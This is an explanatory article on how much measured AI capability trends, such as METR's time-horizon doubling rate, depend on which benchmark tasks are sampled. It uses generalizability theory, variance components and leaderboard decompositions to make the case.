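# How much of a measured AI capability trend is an artefact of task sampling

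## What a capability trend is and where the choice of tasks enters it

An AI capability trend is a line through the measured abilities of successive AI models. People treat its slope as the pace of AI progress. The measurements come from benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Nobody can test a model on all the work it might do, so benchmark builders select some tasks, usually a few dozen to a few hundred. A different selection might have shown faster or slower progress. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much such choices matter. Psychologists developed it for tests of people, where a score depends partly on which questions were asked and who graded the answers, and researchers now apply it to AI.

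The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. That length has been doubling every few months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, so it matters a good deal whether the chart's slope is right.

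### How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark tests models on work that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug, finding something on the web or handling a customer's complaint. A task consists of written instructions, whatever files or tools the work needs, and usually a program that checks the result. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its state and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calls one model together with one scaffold a system, and strictly speaking the system passes or fails the task.

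The scaffold can change a model's score a lot. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small test on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which three models attempted the same 15 tasks under each of four scaffolds. GPT-4o's average score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. Each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, so luck may explain part of the gap.

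A run is one attempt by one system at one task. The same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat the attempt. METR launches six runs per task, according to its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Averaging the runs gives a success rate for each task, and averaging those rates across tasks gives the system's score on the suite, the whole set of tasks.

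Many suites also contain task families, groups of similar tasks whose results tend to move together. In one of METR's families, the tasks are to create crossword puzzles of different sizes. Ten crossword tasks reveal less about a model than ten unrelated tasks would, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of four then counts as half a task, and the family counts as two.

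### The time horizon

A score of 60% on a benchmark is hard to interpret, and the benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly everything in it. Kwa and colleagues at METR wanted a scale with meaning outside the benchmark, so they used the time people take to complete each task. Their original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

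METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the ordinary average taken on a logarithmic scale. Where a task has no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put these at 29% of the 228 tasks in the later version of the suite. The human time is a measure of the task's difficulty, not of how long an AI takes to complete it. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

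Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human performance. It then fits a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task and t is the task's human completion time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the probability of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

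To get the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the fitted horizon's doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, they estimated this at 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the estimate of h does not use release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential growth.

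In an invented example, model A succeeds in 80% of runs on tasks that take people 7.5 minutes, 50% on 30-minute tasks and 20% on two-hour tasks. With logarithms to base 2, a curve with h = 30 minutes and β = 0.7 fits all three success rates. A two-hour task is two doublings longer than h, so the expression inside σ is 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4, and σ(−1.4) is about 0.20. Twelve months later, two companies release models B and C, with horizons of 160 and 90 minutes. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 120 minutes, which is two doublings above model A's 30 minutes, so the doubling time is six months.

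### What the choice of tasks can distort

Suppose the evaluator in this example had picked other tasks. The table gives the original result and three alternatives, also invented.

| Suite | Model A (month 0) | Model B (month 12) | Model C (month 12) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 min | 160 min | 90 min | 6 months |
| Harder for every model | 15 min | 80 min | 45 min | 6 months |
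| Better suited to C than to B | 30 min | 90 min | 160 min | 6 months |
| Harder for A only | 15 min | 160 min | 90 min | 4 months |

A suite that is harder for every model halves each model's level, or horizon, but leaves the doubling time unchanged. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model can do an afternoon's work, but not to someone who only cares about pace. Tasks that happen to suit C reverse the ranking of the two newer models, also without changing the slope. The slope changes only in the last row, where the change of tasks lowers the older model's horizon but not those of the newer models.

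Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon. Tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard models find them, so an easier or harder selection shifts every model's estimated horizon in the same direction. Errors in the human times seem to have much the same effect. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the reanalysis could not check because the data were missing.

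### How tasks distort it

The simplest way the choice of tasks can affect a measured trend is through chance. Even if everyone agreed on the pool of tasks, a sample of a hundred would never match it exactly. The mismatch can be large because tasks of equal length differ so much. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its 50% success rate at that length depended heavily on how many tasks of each kind the suite contained.

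Repeating the runs does little about this. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs had the same outcome. If runs were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes humans, the figure would have been about 60%. A seventh run at a task the model always fails adds almost no information, but a new task might add some.

Task sampling matters most where tasks are scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the model solved most of them.

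A different problem arises when the pool of tasks is unlike the work of interest. Adding more tasks of the same kind then makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to that work. METR's tasks are self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. Yet *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes how people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of human knowledge work.

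Kwa and colleagues tried to estimate the gap by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. With each additional point, success rates fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted. But progress looked similar in the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both. Within that range, messiness seems to lower success rates without much changing how fast they improve. The suite had no tasks as messy as writing a research paper, so it is unknown whether this holds for such work.

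Finally, the suite may change between measurements. Evaluators add harder tasks when the old ones become too easy for models, and remove tasks that turn out to be broken. If the old and new tasks differ in more than length, part of the apparent progress (or lack of it) comes from the switch. When METR (2026) moved from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

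### Two readings of the question

"How much of the trend is an artefact of task sampling?" can be a question about size. By what percentage would the slope move if someone measured the same models on other tasks? It can also be a question about where the uncertainty comes from. The slope has other sources of error besides the tasks, including the luck of individual runs, the human times and the choice of models to put on the chart. One can ask what share of the slope's error variance is due to tasks. (Variance is the square of the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's error, and it is convenient because the variances of independent sources add up.)

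Tasks can account for a large share of a slope's error variance and still have little effect on the slope. If a slope has a standard error of 5% and tasks account for 90% of the error variance, other tasks would typically move the slope by less than 5%. If the standard error is 40% and tasks account for only 30% of the variance, tasks alone would still give the slope a standard error of about 22% (the square root of 0.3, multiplied by 40). A forecaster needs to know how much other tasks would move the slope, while an evaluator deciding whether to pay for more tasks or more runs needs to know the share of the variance due to tasks.

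The published interval of 171 to 249 days, about 19% either way, is closer to the percentage. Kwa and colleagues obtained it with a bootstrap, which resamples the data and measures how much the result varies. They resampled task families, then tasks, then runs, and repeated this 10,000 times. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in both the tasks and the runs, but it treats the list of models as fixed.

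### The vocabulary of generalizability theory

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats a benchmark as a sample. A set of 200 coding problems is one draw from all possible coding problems, and another draw would rank models somewhat differently. The universe is the full set of conditions to which a result should generalize. For METR's suite, it might be all self-contained software tasks that a program can score and that take a person up to 30 hours. Hardy and colleagues warn that generalizing to more tasks of the same kind does not show that a benchmark represents real uses. If the tasks come from a universe that differs from the work of interest, no analysis of the scores will reveal the mismatch.

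The object of measurement is whatever the evaluator wants to distinguish using the scores. On a leaderboard that could be models or systems, and what counts as error depends on which is chosen. For example, some models work unusually well with a particular scaffold. Hardy and colleagues observe that this matters to a company choosing a system to deploy but is noise for someone ranking the models themselves. In a capability trend, the object is the rate of progress.

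A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the tasks, the scaffolds or the runs. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, the models were the object of measurement and the facets were four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The researchers treated both facets as random, meaning that they took these scaffolds and benchmarks as samples of others like them. They did this because they wanted to know whether a model would keep its position if the scaffold or benchmark changed. If they had cared only about those four benchmarks, the benchmarks would have been a fixed condition and would not have contributed sampling error.

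Each source of variation in the scores has its own variance component. If every model passes the easy tasks and fails the hard ones, the component for tasks is large, but this does not distort a ranking of models that all took the same tasks. A model-by-task interaction arises when some models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, perhaps because a model memorized the answer to one question. In the invented table, the suite that was harder for every model shows a difference between tasks, and the suite that favoured C shows an interaction. The suite that was harder only for A also shows an interaction, which distorts the trend because it is correlated with release date. Measuring an interaction requires repeated runs. The Stanford chapter explains that with a single run for each model and task, a model's unusual strength on a task cannot be distinguished from a lucky guess.

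Models and tasks are crossed when every model attempts every task. Tasks are nested in families because each task belongs to only one family, and likewise in benchmarks. Leaderboards are often only partly crossed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed includes 21 models and two scaffolds for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance, but has results for only 34 of the 42 possible model-scaffold pairs.

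Crossing models with tasks, so that different models attempt the same tasks, allows task difficulty to cancel out of a trend. If older models took only an old suite and newer models only a new one, the tasks would be nested in generations of models, and a harder suite would look like slower progress. Running some models on both suites avoids this problem, as METR did with 14 of its 33 models when it enlarged its suite.

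## How task variance affects scores, rankings and trends in theory

When every model attempts the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out of the comparison. Other effects of the choice of tasks remain, and generalizability theory has formulas for their size. The psychologists who developed these formulas could fit only a few realistic tasks into a test because each took so long, and evaluators of AI agents now have the same problem.

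### One error term or several

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a person's score as the sum of a true score and a single error. A US Navy study described in the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) shows why a single error term is too crude. Twenty-six machinist's mates each did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, such as reading gauges and operating equipment, while two retired machinist's mates scored every step. The two examiners' total scores correlated at about 0.99, but the test's reliability, measured by consistency across tasks, was only 0.72 because different sailors did well on different tasks.

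Both figures are correct. The 0.99 measures how closely another examiner's scores would match these, and the 0.72 measures how closely scores on other tasks would match them. Classical theory treats all error as a single quantity, so it cannot combine the two figures.

Generalizability theory assigns a separate variance to each source of error. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) lists Ronald Fisher and Cyril Burt among those whose work between 1920 and 1955 influenced the theory. Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam completed most of the basic theory in technical reports in 1960 and 1961. They and Nanda published the founding book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972, and Brennan published his own book on the theory in 2001.

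The method starts with a G-study (G for generalizability), which estimates the variance components from a set of scores. A D-study (D for decision) then uses them to calculate how reliable a different design would be, such as a test with twice as many tasks. The calculation treats tasks as random draws from the universe of tasks. Brennan admits that this is almost never literally true but considers it a useful idealization.

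### Task sampling in tests of people

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared five hands-on tests, three of schoolchildren and two of military personnel. In one science test, children ran experiments to find out which of three paper towels absorbed the most water and which surroundings sow bugs prefer. In one military test, Marine Corps riflemen had 35 tasks, from giving CPR to setting up a helicopter landing zone.

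In the table, the person-by-task interaction is the human counterpart of the model-by-task interaction. Reliability means the generalizability coefficient for ranking people, with one examiner.

| Test | People | Person-by-task share of variance | Reliability with one task | Tasks needed for reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
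| California school science | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The interaction was the largest source of variation in all five tests, while disagreement between examiners contributed almost nothing. Most of these tests would need more tasks than their designers could easily include. The National Research Council's rule of thumb is that a reliability between 0.7 and 0.8 is acceptable and between 0.8 and 0.9 is very good. The Council's committee thought that lengthening the military tests much further was impractical, since a single task could take 30 minutes.

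Shavelson and colleagues concluded that task sampling variability "appears to be fact, not artifact". They rejected the objection that these tests used badly matched tasks, partly because the interaction was large even among near-copies of one task. In one exercise, children used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six "mystery boxes", and different children did well on different boxes.

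A test designer can still shrink the interaction by making the tasks more alike. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, warns against this because the scores then generalize to a narrower range of tasks. Psychologists call this trade-off the reliability-validity paradox. A suite of slight variations on one coding puzzle might rank models very consistently, but only on their ability to solve that puzzle.

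A better objection is that most of these people did each task only once, so a bad day could look like a weakness at a particular task. In a smaller part of the science study, 26 children did two tasks in both May and October. The person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variation, and the interaction of person, task and occasion for 59%. Some children did better with the paper towels on one occasion and with the bugs on the other. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a reanalysis by the same group, concluded that the variation they had earlier attributed to task sampling came from both interactions.

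The Marine Corps results look different. The National Research Council reports a reliability of about 0.90 when infantrymen repeated the same test, but 0.78 between two versions with different tasks, so changing the tasks mattered more than changing the day. METR's suite resembles the Marines' test more than the children's in this respect, since most pairs of a model and a task gave the same outcome on every run.

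### Reliability of rankings and of absolute scores

To apply the theory to AI, put models in place of people and runs in place of occasions. Suppose every model makes r runs at each of n tasks. The result of model m's run k at task t is

X(m,t,k) = μ + a(m) + b(t) + c(m,t) + e(m,t,k)

Here μ is the average over all models and tasks, a(m) is how far model m is above or below that average, and b(t) is how easy task t is. The interaction c(m,t) is how much better the model does on this task than its general ability and the task's difficulty would suggest. The last term, e(m,t,k), is the luck of the run. These four effects have variances σ²m, σ²t, σ²mt and σ²e. (The symbol σ² always means a variance here, and has no connection with the logistic function σ in the time horizon formula.)

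A model's score is its average over n tasks with r runs each. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n, so the task effect contributes σ²t/n to the variance of the score, the model-task interaction contributes σ²mt/n, and the runs contribute σ²e/(nr).

Now subtract one model's score from another's. The average task effect is the same number in both scores, because both models took the same tasks, so it disappears. Only the interaction and the luck of the runs can change the ranking. The generalizability coefficient is therefore

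Eρ² = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mt/n + σ²e/(nr))

Brennan interprets the coefficient as roughly the correlation to expect between scores on two separately drawn tests of the same length. If it is 0.93, model scores on a second suite of n tasks from the same universe should correlate at about 0.93 with scores on the original suite.

Some decisions depend on the score itself. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, gives the example of the written driving test, where a candidate passes or fails by the number of wrong answers, however well other people do. A claim that a model can complete 60% of some kind of work is similar. An unusually easy set of tasks would now mislead, so the task variance belongs in the error:

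Φ = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²t/n + σ²mt/n + σ²e/(nr))

This stricter measure is the dependability coefficient. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) contains both formulas, written for benchmarks with repeated runs. It estimates the variances by subtraction. The observed spread of model scores overstates σ²m because it includes error, so the program estimates the spread that the interaction and the runs would produce on their own and subtracts it. With only one run per task, the interaction can't be separated from luck. The program can still calculate the reliability of a single-run suite, but it can't run a D-study of how much extra runs would help.

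An invented benchmark has variances of 0.02 for models, 0.10 for tasks, 0.06 for the model-by-task interaction and 0.06 for runs. They add up to 0.24, which is the total variance of pass-or-fail results when 40% (or 60%) of runs succeed. Each model runs each task four times.

| Tasks | Error variance for rankings | Ranking coefficient | Error variance for absolute scores | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
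| 50 | 0.0015 | 0.93 | 0.0035 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.0075 | 0.73 | 0.0175 | 0.53 |

With 50 tasks, for instance, the error variance for rankings is 0.06/50 + 0.06/200 = 0.0015. Its square root is 0.039, so a model's standing relative to the others is typically wrong by about 4 percentage points, and its absolute score by about 6. With ten tasks, the errors are about 9 and 13 points.

The task variance in this example is five times the model variance, but it doesn't affect the ranking because task difficulty cancels out. The ranking coefficient with 50 tasks would still be 0.93 if all tasks were equally hard. The reliability of the ranking depends on how large the interaction is compared with the differences between models, and on how many tasks it is averaged over.

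This depends on every model taking the same tasks. According to Hardy and colleagues, such effects cancel only when the things compared share the same conditions and weights. If each model in the example took its own random set of 50 tasks, one model might get an easier set than another, and the ranking coefficient would fall from 0.93 to 0.85.

By the same formula, running each task an unlimited number of times instead of four would raise the ranking coefficient only from 0.93 to 0.94, because the interaction would remain. Spreading the original 200 runs over 200 tasks, with one run each, would raise it to 0.97. This comparison ignores the cost of creating tasks, which is often why evaluators repeat old ones.

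A coefficient depends on the models being compared as well as the tasks in the suite. If the leaderboard contained only the best models, and the variance between them were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the same 50 tasks with the same errors would have a ranking coefficient of 0.57. A suite can therefore separate this year's models from those of three years ago but be nearly useless for comparing this month's releases. Because coefficients depend on the models in this way, Brennan recommends reporting error variances alongside them.

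### From rankings to trends

The choice of tasks has long complicated the measurement of trends in international school tests. PISA, an OECD study, tests 15-year-olds in many countries and reports how each country's average changes between rounds. A different choice of questions would have given a somewhat different change. *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) explains that PISA regularly reports a "linking error" for this, separately from the error from testing only a sample of students. The OECD takes the linking error into account when deciding whether a country's change is statistically significant. *Estimating linking error in PIRLS*, a paper by Martin, Mullis and colleagues on a similar study of children's reading, attributes linking error both to changes in the pool of questions and to shifts in how the repeated questions function.

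A capability trend runs through many models with different release dates, so it needs a slightly different formula. The one below is an original application of the standard linear mixed model, a regression with several sources of random variation, and does not come from any of the works cited. Let x(i) be the release date of model i, in years. The score of model i on run k at task t is

y(i,t,k) = α + b·x(i) + u(i) + τ(t) + γ(t)·x(i) + w(i,t) + e(i,t,k)

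The trend over the whole universe of tasks is α + b·x(i), where b is the true rate of progress. The term u(i) is how much better or worse model i is than its release date suggests. For each task t, τ(t) accounts for its difficulty, and γ(t) is how much faster or slower than average newer models improve on it. The remaining interaction between model and task is w(i,t), and e(i,t,k) is the random variation between runs.

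Average each model's results over the suite and fit a straight line by least squares. The task difficulties τ(t) add the same constant to every model's average, so they move the line up or down without tilting it. The average of the task speeds γ(t) goes straight into the slope. If the suite happens to contain tasks on which progress is unusually fast, the fitted trend is too steep by exactly that average. The other effects tilt the line only if they happen to favour older or newer models. When these effects are independent of each other, the variance of the slope is

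σ²γ/n + [σ²u + (σ²w + σ²e/r)/n] / Sxx

Sxx measures the spread of release dates. It is the sum of the squared distances between each model's release date and the average date. A model released near the start or end of the period adds much more to Sxx than one released near the middle.

In an invented example, each task measures a model's ability in doublings of task length. (Real tasks give only a pass or a fail, which causes a complication discussed below.) Ten models come out at even intervals over two years, so Sxx is 4.07. The true slope is three doublings per year, or a doubling time of four months. The task speeds have a variance of 1, so progress on most tasks is between one and five doublings per year. The variance of the remaining interaction is 4, the variance of the models' scatter about the trend is 0.25, and there are 50 tasks. The example leaves out chance variation between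 runs.

| Source of error in the slope | Term | Size in the example | Smaller with more tasks? | Smaller with more models or years? | Smaller with more runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks yield at different speeds | σ²γ/n | 0.020 | Yes | No | No |
| Models scatter about the trend | σ²u/Sxx | 0.061 | No | Yes | No |
| Remaining model-by-task interaction | σ²w/(n·Sxx) | 0.020 | Yes | Yes | No |
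| Luck of the runs | σ²e/(n·r·Sxx) | ignored | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The total variance of the slope is about 0.101, and the two task-related sources account for about 39% of it. The standard error of the slope is the square root of the total, 0.32 doublings per year, or about 11% of the slope. If tasks were the only source of error, the standard error would be 0.20, or about 7%. A 95% interval for the doubling time based on tasks alone would run from about 3.5 to 4.6 months.

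Using 100 tasks instead of 50 would reduce the overall standard error from 0.32 to about 0.285, and even an unlimited number of tasks would reduce it only to 0.25. With the original 50 tasks, testing 20 models over the same two years would also reduce it to 0.25. But however many models the evaluator tests on these 50 tasks, the standard error cannot fall below 0.14, about 5% of the slope, because the tasks have different speeds.

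The California science test had the same kind of floor. When Shavelson and colleagues used it to compare schools, testing more children per school averaged out individual children's strengths and weaknesses, but not the effect of tasks on which a whole school did unusually well, perhaps because its teachers had covered the topic.

As more models come out, the tasks' share of the error grows even though the trend becomes more precise, so a rising share does not by itself mean that the trend estimate is getting worse. If the ten models are spread over four years instead of two, the standard error of the slope falls to 0.20, while the tasks' share of the error variance rises from 39% to 62%.

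The tasks' share of the error also depends on whether the models count as a sample. If the question is the underlying rate of progress, the scatter of models counts as error, since the companies could have released somewhat better or worse ones. It doesn't count if the question is only how these ten models would have fared on other tasks. Tasks then supply all of the error in the example, which ignores random variation between runs, but the standard error due to tasks is still 7% of the slope. Kwa and colleagues' bootstrap for METR's trend addresses this second question, because it keeps the list of models fixed.

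### Why task difficulty does not cancel from time horizons

The slope formula assumes that every task counts equally for every model, which is true of an average score on a fixed suite but not of a time horizon. A model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of what the model can do. If a model almost always succeeds at one-minute tasks, one more success on them adds almost no information about its horizon.

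According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, when a model succeeds at a task with probability P, an attempt contributes information in proportion to P(1 − P). This product is largest, at 0.25, when P is 0.5, and approaches zero as P nears 0 or 1. For example, suppose two models have horizons of 30 minutes and eight hours, and both have the curve from the earlier example, with a steepness of 0.7 per doubling.

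| Human time for the task | Information about the 30-minute model | Information about the 8-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 hours | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 8 hours | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Now suppose the suite consists of one task of each length, and the 30-minute task happens to be as hard for every model as a typical one-hour task. If the steepness of the curve stays fixed, the weaker model's expected horizon is a little over half a doubling too short. The stronger model's is only about 0.15 of a doubling too short, because that estimate depends mainly on the eight-hour task. The measured gap between them is therefore about 4.4 doublings instead of the true four. If the models were released 16 months apart, the doubling time would appear to be 3.6 months instead of four.

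If all three tasks had been one doubling too hard, both horizons would have been a full doubling too short, but the gap between them would have been right. The slope is distorted when the short tasks are harder or easier for their length than the long ones. In Hardy and colleagues' terms, the two models share conditions but have different weights. METR also fits the steepness separately for each model, which complicates the weights, but an old model's horizon still depends mainly on short tasks and a new model's on long ones.

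Unlike the errors in the slope formula, these errors go in the same direction for models with similar horizons, because those models' estimates depend on the same tasks. Testing more such models therefore does not average the errors out. The total number of tasks also matters less than the number near each model's limit. A suite of 200 tasks might have only a handful that give much information about the newest model. A longer record reduces the effect on the slope. An error of half a doubling at one end of the trend changes the slope by about a quarter of a doubling per year if the record covers two years, but by less than a tenth if it covers six.

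Difficulty cancels in plain average scores, but with pass-or-fail tasks the trend still depends on which tasks are in the suite, because a task adds to the slope only while models are going from failing it to passing it. If many tasks in the suite take people about an hour, the average will rise sharply when models reach that length and then level off, even if ability is growing steadily. In the slope formula this appears as a large σ²γ, because during any given period models improve quickly on some tasks and not at all on others. The time horizon avoids most of this by allowing for task length, but its slope then depends on how hard the tasks are for their length.

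### Tasks that come in families

All the formulas so far divide by the number of tasks, which assumes that the tasks are independent draws. Tasks from the same family are not. The remedy is to split the interaction into a part that the whole family shares, σ²mf, and a part specific to the task, σ²mt(f). With F families and n tasks in total, the same number in each family, the error variance for rankings becomes

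σ²mf/F + (σ²mt(f) + σ²e/r)/n

Hardy and colleagues use an expression of the same form for tasks within benchmarks. The error from variance shared within families shrinks only when the suite gains families. If the 50 tasks in the invented benchmark come in ten families of five, and half of the interaction variance of 0.06 is shared within families, the error variance rises from 0.0015 to 0.0039 and the ranking coefficient falls from 0.93 to 0.84. Adding more tasks to the same ten families could raise the coefficient to at most 0.87. Hardy and colleagues prove the equivalent result for benchmarks: with a fixed number of tasks, spreading them over more benchmarks improves the ranking whenever some models do unusually well on particular benchmarks. They assume that the new benchmarks are as informative as the old ones and cost nothing extra to set up.

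The slope formula needs the same change. Both σ²γ and σ²w split into a family part, divided by F, and a task part, divided by n. If half of each variance is shared within ten families of five tasks, the error variance due to tasks in the trend example is 0.119, triple the 0.040 obtained by treating the 50 tasks as unrelated. Tasks then account for 66% of the slope's error variance instead of 39%, and the slope's standard error from tasks alone is about 11% instead of 7%.

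Families of different sizes make the problem worse, because one large family can dominate the average. For the part of the interaction that tasks in the same family share, the effective number of families is one divided by the sum of the squares of each family's share of the total weight. For example, a suite might have one family of 25 tasks and 25 unrelated tasks, each counted as a family of one. If every task has equal weight, the large family has half the total weight, and the effective number of families is only about four. Under METR's square-root weighting, the large family has a sixth of the total weight, and the effective number is 18.

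## What variance decompositions of agent leaderboards find

How much task choice affects leaderboard results depends on the sizes of the variance components, which have to be estimated from data. Hardy and colleagues did this for AI agents using 29,923 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests many models on nine agent benchmarks.

The nine benchmarks contain 1,117 tasks. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In Online-Mind2Web, the agent performs tasks on live websites, such as finding used Audis made before 2015 and sorting them by price. USACO uses problems from a programming olympiad. The data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and the same language model at two reasoning settings counts as two models.

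Only nine models appear on every benchmark. Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark. Comparisons across benchmarks therefore depend heavily on those nine models and on one general-purpose scaffold used on eight of the benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues also used the Harbor Index, a set of 82 deliberately hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, mainly to check their results on combining benchmarks. Nine models attempted these tasks in 18 model-scaffold combinations. The analysis required at least three tasks per benchmark, and only 13 of the 29 benchmarks have that many. (The total number of runs given in the paper's introduction fits the ten benchmarks with at least four tasks instead.) Most of the 13 have five tasks or fewer, which is too few to reveal much about task effects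 within a benchmark.

### Splitting pass-or-fail results into components

The formulas in the previous section add effects directly to a score. With pass-or-fail results, that can produce probabilities below zero or above one. Hardy and colleagues avoid this by adding the effects on a log-odds scale:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = average + benchmark + task + model + scaffold + interactions

Here p is the probability of success, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. An effect of 0.7 doubles the odds. That raises a 50% chance of success to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%.

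The statistical model treats each kind of effect as random draws with their own variance, but the logistic formula fixes the variance for the luck of a single run at π²/3, or about 3.29. The other variances are measured relative to that value.

The Bayesian estimation starts from a loose assumption about how large each variance could be and updates it with the data, which gives a range of plausible values instead of one number. With such patchy data, the more common frequentist methods can estimate a poorly measured variance as exactly zero, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

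The table gives the estimates for all nine benchmarks together. The last column assumes that every model takes the same tasks with the same scaffolds.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Share of total variance | Can it distort a ranking of models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 29.9% | No |
| Task within benchmark | 2.41 | 29.7% | No |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 4.0% | No |
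| Scaffold by benchmark | 0.69 | 3.1% | No |
| Scaffold by task | 1.03 | 5.5% | No |
| Model | 0.78 | 3.2% | This is the signal |
| Model by task | 0.88 | 4.0% | Yes |
| Model by benchmark | 0.52 | 1.5% | Yes |
| Model by scaffold | 0.36 | 0.8% | Yes |
| Model by scaffold by benchmark | 0.55 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Luck of the run and anything left over | 1.81 | 16.8% | Yes |

Tasks vary in difficulty far more than models vary in ability. If an average model has a 50% chance of solving an average task, it has about an 8% chance of solving a task one standard deviation harder. A model one standard deviation better than average would have only a 69% chance of solving the average task.

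The model-by-task interaction accounts for about a quarter more variance than overall differences between models. So a model's performance on any one task depends slightly more on its particular strengths and weaknesses than on its general ability.

### How a 3% share can give a reliability above 0.9

The 3.2% model share applies to a single run at a single task, whereas a benchmark score averages many tasks. Suppose every model attempts the same 100 tasks from one benchmark, once each and with the same scaffold. Differences in task difficulty then don't affect the ranking. The model-by-task interaction and random variation between runs together make up 20.8% of the variance, and averaging over 100 tasks reduces this to about 0.2%. If these were the only errors, the reliability of the ranking would be 3.2/(3.2 + 0.2), or about 0.94, compared with 0.13 for a single task.

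That 0.13 is close to the 0.12 reliability of a one-task test for Marine Corps riflemen. The scales differ, so the match is rough, but AI models do not seem unusually consistent across tasks compared with people.

Adding tasks from the same benchmark does not reduce the other errors. These arise because some models do unusually well on a whole benchmark, with a particular scaffold, or with a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark. These three interactions account for 3.9% of the variance, more than overall differences between models do. If the aim is to rank models across benchmarks and scaffolds in general, the reliability of the same 100 tasks drops from 0.94 to about 0.44.

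Srinivasan (2026) found similarly small shares on three benchmarks, TheAgentCompany, τ²-bench and AppWorld. Differences between agents accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, and the agent-by-task interaction for 7% to 23%. These shares are also compatible with a reliable ranking. Ignoring random variation between runs, an agent share of 3% and an interaction of 23% would give a reliability of about 0.93 with 100 tasks and 0.72 with 20.

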